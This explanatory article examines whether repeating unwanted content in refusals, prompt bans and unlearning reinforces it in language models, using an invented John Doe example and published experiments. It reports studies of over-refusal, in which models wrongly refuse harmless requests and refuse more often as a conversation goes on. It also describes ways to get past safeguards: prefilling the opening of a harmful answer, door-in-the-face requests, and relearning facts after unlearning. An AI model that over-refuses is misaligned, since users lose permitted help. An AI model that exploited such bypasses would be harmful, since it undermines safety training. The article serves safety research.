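# Does repeating unwanted content in refusals and unlearning reinforce it in language models?

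## What it means for training to reinforce a text

A large language model learns to predict text piece by piece from very large collections of writing. Its developers don't want it to repeat some of what it learns, such as private facts about people, false claims, and instructions for causing harm. Many of the remedies expose the model to the same text again. A refusal may restate the request it turns down, and "unlearning", which aims to remove information from a finished model, may train on the sentence it is meant to remove. Some researchers suspect that this repetition reinforces the unwanted content. Whether it does depends on how training uses the text and on what "reinforce" means.

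This section borrows its example, an invented man named John Doe, from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning for LLMs* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026). John Doe is a carpenter. A model has learned to complete "John Doe works as a" with "carpenter", and its developer wants it to stop. She could place an instruction above every conversation telling the model not to say that John Doe is a carpenter. She could train it on a refusal: "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a carpenter." She could train it on the sentence with a warning attached, "The next claim is private and nobody should repeat it: John Doe is a carpenter." Or she could train against the sentence, making those words less likely. The word "carpenter" appears in all four cases, but the model only reads it in the instruction, learns to write it in the refusal and after the warning, and learns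 to avoid it when trained against the sentence.

### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three words could follow "John Doe works as a", with logits of 4 for "carpenter", 2 for "teacher" and 1 for "nurse". Their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

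Training uses the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if that token is "carpenter" and about 3.2 if it is "nurse". After each batch of text, the training program shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Training on "John Doe works as a carpenter" therefore pushes the logit of "carpenter" up in proportion to 1 − 0.84, and pushes each rival down in proportion to its own probability. These pushes weaken as the probability of "carpenter" approaches 1. A step of size one on these three logits would raise that probability from 84 to 87 percent.

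A real model uses the same weights for all its predictions, so an update computed for one sentence also shifts its predictions in others, sometimes unrelated ones.

### Which words the training counts

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on prompts paired with good responses. They normally add a loss mask, a setting that lets the model read certain tokens in training while leaving those tokens out of the loss. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the choice as two weights, one for the prompt and one for the response. Apart from a factor that averages over tokens, the loss for a prompt $p$ and a response $r$ is

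$$L = -\lambda_p \sum_j \log P(p_j \mid p_{<j}) \;-\; \lambda_r \sum_j \log P(r_j \mid p, r_{<j})$$

and the convention is $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$.

In one training example, a user asks "Is John Doe a carpenter?" and the assistant gives the refusal above. The mask removes the question from the loss, so nothing pushes the model towards producing it. Every token in the refusal counts towards the loss, so training raises the probability of "carpenter" after "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a". The model still takes the masked question as input, and the update still alters how the weights process it.

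Training practice also varies. For conversations with several turns, the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes two common masks, one that counts only the assistant's final message and one that counts all of the assistant's messages. If the assistant names Doe's trade in a training conversation, the user objects, and the assistant declines to repeat it, the second mask trains the model on the disclosure as well as the refusal. Not everyone gives prompts zero weight, either. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned 525 models with different weights, and in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best result came with some weight on the prompt. They used general instruction data and tested general ability. Putting weight on the prompts in safety data would train the model to write harmful requests as well as refusals.

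Safety fine-tuning is further training of this kind on examples of safe behaviour, including refusals. In preference optimisation, each example has one prompt and two answers, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For Doe, the preferred answer might be "I don't know" and the rejected one "He is a carpenter". The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), divides the probability the model now gives each answer by the probability a fixed reference model gives it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the loss is lower when this ratio is larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. The loss depends on how the two ratios compare, so it doesn't determine the final probability of either answer.

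Unlearning needs two collections of examples. The forget set holds what the method should remove, here the questions about Doe's trade with their answers. The retain set holds what it should leave intact, which might include facts about other people and ordinary sentences about carpentry. In the definition that *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives, the ideal result is a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the forget set. Retraining is expensive, so practical methods minimise a sum instead:

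$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The simplest forget loss is the next-token loss with a minus sign in front. Training with this loss on the unlearning target, the exact passage to be forgotten, is called gradient ascent. It lowers the logit of "carpenter" where ordinary training would have raised it. DPO has a similar effect on rejected answers, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models this effect as ordinary training with a negative learning rate.

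### Three senses of "reinforce"

In the plainest sense, training reinforces a text if the text becomes likelier in the same context. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measure this with a "memorization score":

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{original context})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{original context})}$$

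A score of 1 means no change. The developer could compute it for "carpenter" after "John Doe works as a".

Many unlearning studies score written answers instead. A common metric is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with the correct one. It can miss large changes in probability if the model always writes the most likely token. "Carpenter" could rise from 0.1 to 10 percent and never appear. Scholten and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 answers to each question and kept the score of the one closest to the truth. An answer with a 1 percent chance would appear at least once in about 63 percent of such samples.

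Training can also make a text likelier in other contexts. For this spillover Sun and colleagues have a "priming score", which is the same ratio averaged over a set of different openings:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{other contexts}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{other context})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{other context})}\right]$$

Researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of twelve keywords (colours, places, foods and jobs). In a separate experiment for each text, they inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples. One text linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, the tested model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion", and it described sand and human skin as vermilion. Such spillover was much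 weaker when the test prompts were about another theme, such as countries.

The keyword's probability before training predicted how far it would spread. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. If the same pattern held for Doe, training again on a sentence the model already completes confidently should make the word spread only slightly, while training on the same word in a surprising place might make it spread further. This is an extrapolation, because the texts were meant for the model to learn and included no refusals or warnings. The score also measures only a single word, so it would not reflect a rise in "joiner" or "woodworker".

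A refusal that restates the unwanted content shows why the two scores need to be reported separately. Training on "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a carpenter" will normally raise the probability of "carpenter" in that exact position, almost by definition. By the memorization score, this reinforces the word, but the developer may not mind. She is concerned with what the model predicts after "John Doe works as a", which is a different context. Spillover between contexts can also do damage by lowering the word's probability. A method that makes "carpenter" unlikely everywhere removes Doe's secret but also makes the model worse at writing about carpenters.

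In the remaining sense, training reinforces a text if it makes the fact easier to recover, either from the model's internal states or by training the model a little more, even if the model never writes it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured what the internal states hold. For each question, it paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, while another came from a linear classifier, a simple statistical method trained on the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a question and an answer. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, measured knowledge was on average 40 percent higher with the classifier, ranging from 14 percent higher for a Llama model to 57 percent for a Gemma model. For 9 percent of the questions,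 the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. These models had not undergone unlearning, so a gap between what a model holds and what it writes can exist before any unlearning starts.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether further training could recover unlearned facts. They chose facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest, where a model that had lost the facts would not improve. For knowledge from the model's initial training, retraining restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, as long as unlearning had left the model's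 other abilities largely intact. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would score above zero, but far too low to explain the 88 percent. A similar test for Doe would be to unlearn the trades of a few hundred invented people, including Doe, retrain the model on most of the others, and see whether "carpenter" returns for Doe.

Both instruments have limits. Deeb and Roger point out that linear classifiers can miss information that a cleverly worded prompt still extracts from the model. They also object to the common practice of counting how many training steps bring a fact back, because without a reliable baseline, one can't tell from the count whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it afresh. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. The retrained model ideally should not recover the content from harmless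 data, but the paper reports that the unlearned model tends to recover it.

### Why the measures come apart

A method can do well on tests of outputs and badly on tests of recovery because the change it makes may be shallow. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) traces some misleading test results to small changes near the logits, which degrade the answers but leave features deeper in the network unchanged. Further training can then undo those changes. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as the earlier erasure, which random drift would not explain.

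*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods meant to remove information from those meant only to suppress it. It suggests that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may require removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression, regardless of what their designers intended.

But a fact can survive unlearning without being reinforced by it. When 88 percent of the accuracy comes back, the unlearning has failed to remove the facts, but it may still have weakened them. To show reinforcement in the recovery sense, a study would have to find that Doe's trade is easier to extract than it was before the developer intervened, and most of the tests above were not designed to measure that. An instruction in the prompt changes no weights, so it cannot reinforce anything beyond the conversation. Within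 the conversation, it might still make the word more likely, as the analogy with people who try not to think of something would suggest.

### The published worry

Scholten and colleagues put the case against repetition most directly, in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They argue that current methods train on the private information they should remove, which "risks reinforcing exposure to sensitive data" and contradicts the principle of using such data as little as possible. The claim about reinforcement is empirical, but the point about data use holds whatever happens inside the model, since somebody has to keep Doe's trade on file and feed it into the training run in order to delete it.

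Scholten and colleagues direct this criticism especially at gradient ascent, which trains on the same fixed sentence throughout and so risks "amplification of private information". This is slightly puzzling, because a small step of gradient ascent lowers the probability of that sentence in its own context. Any amplification must therefore appear elsewhere, as a change in the probability of "carpenter" in unrelated text or as a trace that lets an attacker work out the answer. Scholten and colleagues report side effects of both kinds, but they leave resistance to relearning for future work. Their own method, which trains the model on answers it has generated, doesn't keep the secret out of training entirely either, since they acknowledge that the early answers may contain it.

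## Repeated words in the prompt or the conversation

An instruction not to say that John Doe is a carpenter does not change the model's weights, so it can act only through the context, which is all the text the model reads before it predicts the next token. The same is true of a refusal that stays in the conversation. Both add the word "carpenter" to the context, together with a reason not to write it. Whether the word or the reason has more effect is hard to tell from the published experiments, because most of them compare a prompt that forbids a word with a prompt that never names it. Any difference could come from the prohibition or from the presence of the word.

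### Copying and the heads that oppose it

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested eleven models, with between 125 million and 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After ten repetitions, every model gave the repeated text a much higher probability. Even the random strings went from close to 0 to close to 1, so the effect doesn't require text that makes sense or that appeared in training.

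Repeating just two tokens is enough to start the effect. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens at each repetition. When the fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance between them hardly mattered. If the same holds for ordinary prose, several differently worded warnings that all contain "Doe" and "carpenter" would strengthen the link between the two words, regardless of how the warnings described it.

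In Wikipedia articles, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model that copies earlier words gets a lower next-token loss. But copying can also distort answers. After five multiple-choice examples with a balanced mix of answers, LLaMA-65B correctly answered about 60 percent of the questions whose correct option was D. When the answer to all five examples was D, it correctly answered 77 percent of those questions, while its accuracy on the other questions dropped from 64 to 58 percent.

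Attention heads do the copying. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, and each layer has a number of attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For every position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and brings over a weighted mixture of the information stored there. Suppose the context contains "John Doe is a carpenter" and the model has now reached "John Doe is a" for the second time. When the model first processed "carpenter", a head that attends one place back stored at that position the information that the preceding word was "a". A head in a later layer now attends to that position because it follows an "a", and raises the logit of "carpenter". Researchers call a head that continues a repeated pattern in this way an induction head. When Yan and colleagues prevented every token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the token just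 before it, the reinforcement shrank by a factor of ten, which supports the first step of this account.

Some attention heads instead make a repeated word less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 model. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the context. That prediction makes the head attend to the first "love" and lower the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism explains at least 76.9 percent of the head's effect across ordinary web text. It is triggered by the prediction of a word already in the context and, as described, doesn't require the text to forbid that word. GPT-2 Small was not trained to follow instructions.

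A single mention of "carpenter" can therefore trigger both copying and suppression, so the net effect has to be measured. The experiments with ten repetitions don't establish the net effect of a warning, because a warning usually names a word once or twice and usually goes to a model trained to obey instructions.

### Instructions that forbid a word

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues found a similar problem in people. Telling them not to think of a white bear could make the thought harder to keep away, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. The usual explanation is that people have to keep checking whether the thought has appeared, and the checking brings it to mind, especially when they are distracted.

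Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same pattern in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They built 5,000 prompts from a template with a topic, a ban on mentioning a word, and a distractor, which is further text of up to 1,024 tokens. One prompt contains a request for a text about farm animals, a ban on mentioning sheep, and a sentence about cows and pigs. The distractor stayed on the topic, consisted of bland filler, or restated the surrounding content without the forbidden word. They recorded the probability of the forbidden word at the end of each prompt, without having the model write anything.

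They expressed the result in surprisal, which is the next-token loss with a logarithm to base 2, so that one bit less surprisal means twice the probability. If $\ell$ is the length of the distractor, ranked from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, their measure of rebound is

$$\Delta s(\ell) = s_{\text{base}} - s(\text{forbidden word} \mid \ell)$$

where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the average surprisal of the forbidden word in the prompts with the longest 5 percent of distractors. A positive value means that the word is likelier than in those long prompts.

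By this measure, rebound appeared immediately after the ban in most of the models. It was strongest when the distractor stayed on the topic and weakest when it restated earlier content. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, and its rebound was small or even negative. In a regression over all the prompts, it scored 10.7 bits below Bloom-560M, a much smaller model. Ten bits is a factor of about a thousand in probability. Mann and colleagues suspect that the large share of synthetic text in GPT-OSS-20B's training is responsible, but they didn't test this.

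The baseline makes these results hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues treat the word's probability after the longest prompts as its natural probability, because they assume the instruction loses its effect after a thousand tokens of other text. But those tokens also leave the word "sheep" further back in the text. A positive $\Delta s$ shows that the word is likelier soon after the prompt names it than long after, and ordinary copying would produce that difference without a ban. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. This looks like the fading effect of a recent word, and it fits poorly with the paper's summary, which says that rebound grows with longer distractors. The effect of the topic also has a simple explanation, because a sentence about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a natural next word even if it hasn't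 been forbidden.

A second score in the paper compares each prompt with a matched one that omits the instruction. The matched prompts never name the word, so this score would still combine the effect of forbidding the word with the effect of mentioning it. Separating the two would require prompts that name the word without forbidding it, such as "The farm next door has sheep". Mann and colleagues report no such condition.

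The same difficulty affects their search for the cause inside the model. They disabled each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct in turn and recorded how the forbidden word's probability changed. Heads in the early layers mostly lowered that probability, and typically 15 to 20 heads, concentrated in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound. Those heads may well be ordinary copying heads that would make "sheep" more likely after any mention of it. Disabling heads can also misrepresent their importance, because other heads partly compensate for a missing one, as McDougall and colleagues showed in GPT-2 Small.

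Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used a better baseline. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model received each question once in plain form and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana computed the probability that the answer would begin with that word, $P_0$ without the ban and $P_1$ with it. Since the plain question doesn't contain the word, the difference $P_0 - P_1$ measures the net effect of adding a ban that names it.

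The ban helps a lot when the model was already inclined to say the word. For questions with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, Rana's figures imply that the ban lowered the probability by about 56 percentage points on average. The model still wrote the forbidden word in 44 percent of its answers. For questions with a $P_0$ below 0.2, the ban had almost no effect on average, because the probability fell by 2 points in 942 cases but rose by 41 points in the other 62. Across all 2,500 questions, the ban made the word more likely in about one case in six.

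Rana divides the results into failures, where the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, and successes. The ban raised the word's probability in 27.2 percent of the failures and 12.8 percent of the successes. He calls these increases priming. Part of the gap follows from the definition of failure, because a result only counts as one if the word is likely under the ban. In most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it.

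Some of the increases may be due more to the information in the instruction than to priming. If a model can't otherwise answer a puzzling question, an instruction not to say "Celsius" is a strong hint. A hint would have been especially useful for Rana's questions, which each had a single expected answer and allowed only one word. For John Doe, this matters more than any rebound, because an instruction that names his occupation discloses it to a model that never learned it and to anyone who gets the model to repeat its instructions. Rana suggests banning a category instead, as in "Do not mention any cities", but he left the comparison for later work. The developer could similarly instruct the model not to discuss any private person's occupation.

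Attention patterns don't explain the failures in Rana's data, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 93 percent of the successes as well as 90 percent of the failures. The difference between the two groups emerged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. It lay mostly in the feed-forward networks, which process one position at a time and pushed the output more strongly towards the forbidden word in the failures. When Rana replaced the model's internal state at the last layer with the state from the plain question, the word became more likely in the successes by up to 38 points. In the failures, a similar swap a few layers earlier made the word less likely by up to 15 points, so in those cases the ban had made the word more likely than the plain question did. These results come from one small model answering in single words, and Rana had to rerun every experiment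 after finding errors in his first version.

### What remains inside the model

A model can obey a ban and still represent the forbidden concept internally. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested for this with 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. They combined these concepts with 136 descriptive tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and gave each task to Llama 3.1 8B in five versions. The first added nothing to the task, so the concept was absent. The second asked the model to include a white bear, and the third told it not to mention one. The fourth told it not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The fifth, a control, banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

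For each concept and each layer, they trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations whether a text involved the concept. The probe's output lies between 0 and 1. The scores here come from activations at the tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
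| 8 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A true counterpart of ironic rebound would require a higher score when the prompt forbids the concept than when it asks for it:

$$f(\text{forbidden}) > f(\text{requested})$$

Ramnauth and Scassellati found a different order overall:

$$f(\text{requested}) > f(\text{forbidden}) \gg f(\text{absent})$$

They conclude that the concept persists under a ban but that the ban doesn't make it more active than a request would. The requested concept doesn't always score higher, however. The two scores are practically equal at layer 4, and when the probe used only the last token of the text, the forbidden concept scored 0.67 at layer 3 and the requested one 0.37. The wording of the prompts may explain the last-token result, because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description"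 puts several words after it.

Persistence would be a modest finding if the probe were only detecting the words "white bear" in the prompt. The indirect bans, which describe the concept without naming it, were meant to rule this out. With those bans, the average score in Llama was 0.55, compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same order. But a ban that refers to a large white mammal in the Arctic still describes a polar bear, and a model that understands the prompt has to represent one. The comparison also lacks prompts that mention the concept neutrally. The "requested" prompts ask the model to write about the concept, so their scores in the later layers may be higher partly because the model is preparing to write about it. A ban could leave a concept more active than a passing mention would but less active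 than a request would, and this design would not detect that.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the forbidden concept leaks into the model's writing. The outputs' similarity in meaning to the concept was 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it and 0.284 when the prompt banned it. That difference is small, and outputs written under a ban on something unrelated scored higher still, at 0.299. A ban that named the concept therefore moved the text slightly further from it than an unrelated ban did. The reported rate of explicit leaks is zero, but this is not very informative because the procedure excluded answers that named the forbidden concept. Of 408 outputs under the direct ban, 375 remained. If all 33 missing outputs contained the concept, the actual rate was about 8 percent, compared with the 10 percent of cases in which the model brought up the concept unprompted.

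In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic ran a related test on nine Claude models, the most capable of which was Opus 4.1. In one version, he asked a model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the other, he told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the activations on the written sentence matched a pattern that represents the word. This test avoids two weaknesses of the probe study, because both prompts name the word and the measurement covers text in which the word doesn't occur.

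In every model, the word's representation was weaker under "don't think" than under "think", but in most models it was still stronger than that of words the prompt hadn't mentioned. In Opus 4.1, this trace had faded to the level of unmentioned words by the final layer, from which the model computes its logits, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it stayed above that level through the final layer. Lindsey also tried prompts that contain the word without giving any instruction about it, such as "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions of these prompts was much smaller or absent, so the models were responding to the instruction and not merely to the word "don't". These results agree with the probe study on persistence and give a reason to expect the trace to do less harm in newer models.

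### Refusals that stay in the conversation

A refusal becomes part of the context once the model writes it. If the user asks "Is John Doe a carpenter?" and the model replies "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a carpenter", the refusal repeats words that were already there. If the user asks only what Doe does for a living, the same reply suggests an answer that wasn't already in the conversation. This discloses information, which is harmful even if repeating words has no priming effect.

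In the first case, the extra copy could make "carpenter" slightly easier to elicit later, for instance if the user next asks the model to continue "John Doe is a". But the refusal is also an example of refusing, and models copy that as well. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with the same final question after different earlier turns. The model went on declining to answer about as reliably as before, or slightly more so, after a series of unanswerable questions, but became more likely to attempt an answer it should have withheld after a series of answerable ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which studies harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, found that refusals became more frequent over a conversation when the models' own earlier responses stayed in the context.

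The wording of the refusal may also matter. In *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) had four GPT-4 variants play a car dealer, an estate agent or a stock trader, and instructed them to do something unethical, such as choosing homes for a client by race. They then either let the model reply freely or inserted a fixed reply, which was either a polite refusal along the lines of "I cannot assist with that" or a rebuttal that affirmed ethical principles and rebuked the request. A further message then prompted the model to act. Three of the four models never produced the unwanted output after the rebuttal, but they produced it considerably more often after the polite refusal.

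This result would be good evidence against the worry that repetition reinforces unwanted content if the rebuttals had named what they rejected. The summary by AE Studio, the researchers' organisation, describes what the rebuttals did but doesn't quote them, so we can't tell from it whether they named it. A rebuttal might say "I will not choose homes by race", or it might say only that the request is illegal and wrong. The rebuttals also differed from the refusals in tone and in giving reasons, and either difference could explain the result. Pop and colleagues do show that a short refusal that repeats nothing can be a weak defence in later turns.

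Newer models differ in how they react to their own refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026. The user first made an excessive request, for example to rank every institution of some type by a serious failing and to call anyone who disagreed a fool. After the model refused, the user asked for just one name, as an opinion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave a name in 65.8 percent of these conversations, compared with 29.3 percent when asked directly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one in only 1.7 percent, compared with 24.7 percent when asked directly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also complied less often after refusing.

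Earlier discussion of a topic did not always raise compliance, as it should have if repetition alone made the topic more available. In another arm of the study, the user opened with a harmless factual question about the same type of institution, and all nine models then complied less often than when the user asked directly. Compliance was higher after a refused request on the same topic than after one on an unrelated topic, again in all nine models. Jordan attributes this to the user's concession in asking for less. The shared topic could have contributed, but the drop after the harmless question counts against it as the main cause. No model became significantly more compliant when the refusals came from public benchmarks, where requests typically sought usable material such as instructions or code.

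None of these conversation studies varied only whether the refusal restated the request. A direct test would hold the user's messages fixed and insert either "I can't help with that" or "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a carpenter" as the model's reply. It would then measure the probability of "carpenter" both when the user repeats the question and when the user asks the model to complete a sentence about Doe. The two measurements might well disagree, since repeating the question tends to produce another refusal, while asking for a completion could lead the model to copy the word from earlier in the conversation. Any effect would end with the conversation unless a developer later trained the model on the transcript, which would teach it to write the refusal's words.

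## Refusals whose wording is itself trained on

Fine-tuning a model on "I can't tell you whether John Doe is a carpenter" trains it to write the claim the developer wants it to withhold, though only after the words "I can't tell you whether". Refusals of this kind get into training data easily. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to turn potentially harmful texts into example conversations. It prompted the model to write a user who requests something with problematic elements from the original text, and an assistant who acknowledges the request, declines it and briefly explains what is wrong with it. Such a refusal would be hard to write without naming what was requested.

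### The push on each word

How much likelier the claim becomes in that one place follows from the next-token loss. If $y$ is the token that the refusal contains at some position, the loss there is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first part contributes −1 to the slope for $y$, and the second contributes $p_k$ to the slope for every token $k$. A step of size $\eta$ against this slope changes the logits by

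$$\Delta z_y = \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_k = -\eta\, p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Each token's probability is conditional on the user's question and the refusal up to that point. A token with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9 times the step size, and one that has reached 0.6 gets a push of 0.4 times the step size.

Suppose that each word of "John Doe is a carpenter" is one token. Each has a probability of 0.1 once the model has written "I can't tell you whether" and the words in between, and training raises each to 0.6. The probability of the whole phrase after that opening then rises from

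$$0.1^5 = 0.00001 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.6^5 \approx 0.078$$

Making each token six times as likely made the whole phrase almost 8,000 times as likely. A model that would have continued the opening this way once in 100,000 attempts now does so about once in 13.

The starting probabilities depend on what the user asked. After "Is John Doe a carpenter?", the model's copying heads make the same words likely in the refusal, and a token that already has a probability of 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05. If the user asked what Doe does for a living, "carpenter" isn't in the conversation yet, so the push on it is probably much larger. Training is therefore likely to have the strongest effect on the wording of refusals that reveal the most.

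None of this arithmetic applies to "John Doe works as a", because the refusal contains no such opening. What happens there depends on the weights that both contexts use. For a small step on the weights $\theta$, training on the word $w$ in context $c$ changes its log probability in another context $c'$ by roughly

$$\Delta \log P(w \mid c') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log P(w \mid c') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(w \mid c)$$

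Each gradient lists how strongly every weight affects the word's log probability in that context. The product is positive if the changes that favour "carpenter" in the refusal also favour it after "John Doe works as a", but it can also be zero or negative. The refusal's other words, including "I can't", add their own terms to the same update. The formula doesn't determine the sign of the total, which has to be measured.

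### Spillover into other contexts

The experiments by Sun and colleagues come closest to such a measurement. They compared eight possible predictors of priming, their term for spillover, including the length of the inserted text, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The keyword's probability before training correlated most strongly with priming on average, and the relationship held in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and in Meta's Llama. Even when the inserted text appeared in only one of every twenty training batches, three appearances were enough to produce this relationship.

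The update formula suggests that learning a surprising word might disturb the model's other predictions more, because the word gets a larger update and its probability has further to rise, from perhaps 0.00001 to nearly 1. Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking memorization and priming over the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2, as the explanation predicts, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

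The researchers found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, one text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion, and the rewrite first describes the banana as "a bright red-orange color" before using the word "vermilion". They applied these "stepping-stone" rewrites to the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Rewrites without such intermediate steps reduced priming less. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the keyword's probability themselves while keeping the content the same.

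The other remedy was to discard the largest 8 percent of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced the priming score by a median of 96 percent, while memorization stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding 4 percent had only a mild effect. The researchers found this by accident while testing which changes mattered most, and they can't explain why it works.

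Sun and colleagues inserted facts and stories, not refusals, so applying their results to Doe takes some guesswork. When a refusal repeats a word the user has just typed, that word's probability will usually be well above one in a thousand, where they saw very little priming. A detail that first appears in the refusal could fall below that threshold. Their stepping-stone remedy would have the refusal mention Doe's work with wood before naming his trade, which would put more private information into the training data. Their other remedy, discarding the largest changes, might weaken the refusal itself, since safety training only works if what the model learns from one request spreads to others. Nobody has shown that this method can keep the word out of unrelated contexts while still letting the refusal carry over to other requests.

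### What safety training leaves unchanged

Researchers can also look for spillover in finished models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two safety-trained chat models, based on Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base models. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed, then had both versions of each model predict those answers token by token. The two versions' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

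Qi and colleagues found that training on refusals only slightly changed the model's predictions deep inside a harmful answer. They consider this a weakness, because a model that starts a harmful answer will tend to finish it. When they supplied the first tokens of the harmful answer themselves, the share of harmful outputs from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the supplied opening got longer. The small change is also evidence against a strong effect from repetition, since these predictions should have changed a lot if training on refusals had strongly reinforced harmful content. This evidence is indirect, because the measure they used, KL divergence, shows how much two sets of probabilities differ but not which tokens became more or less likely. The researchers also did not separate refusals that restate the request from stock phrases.

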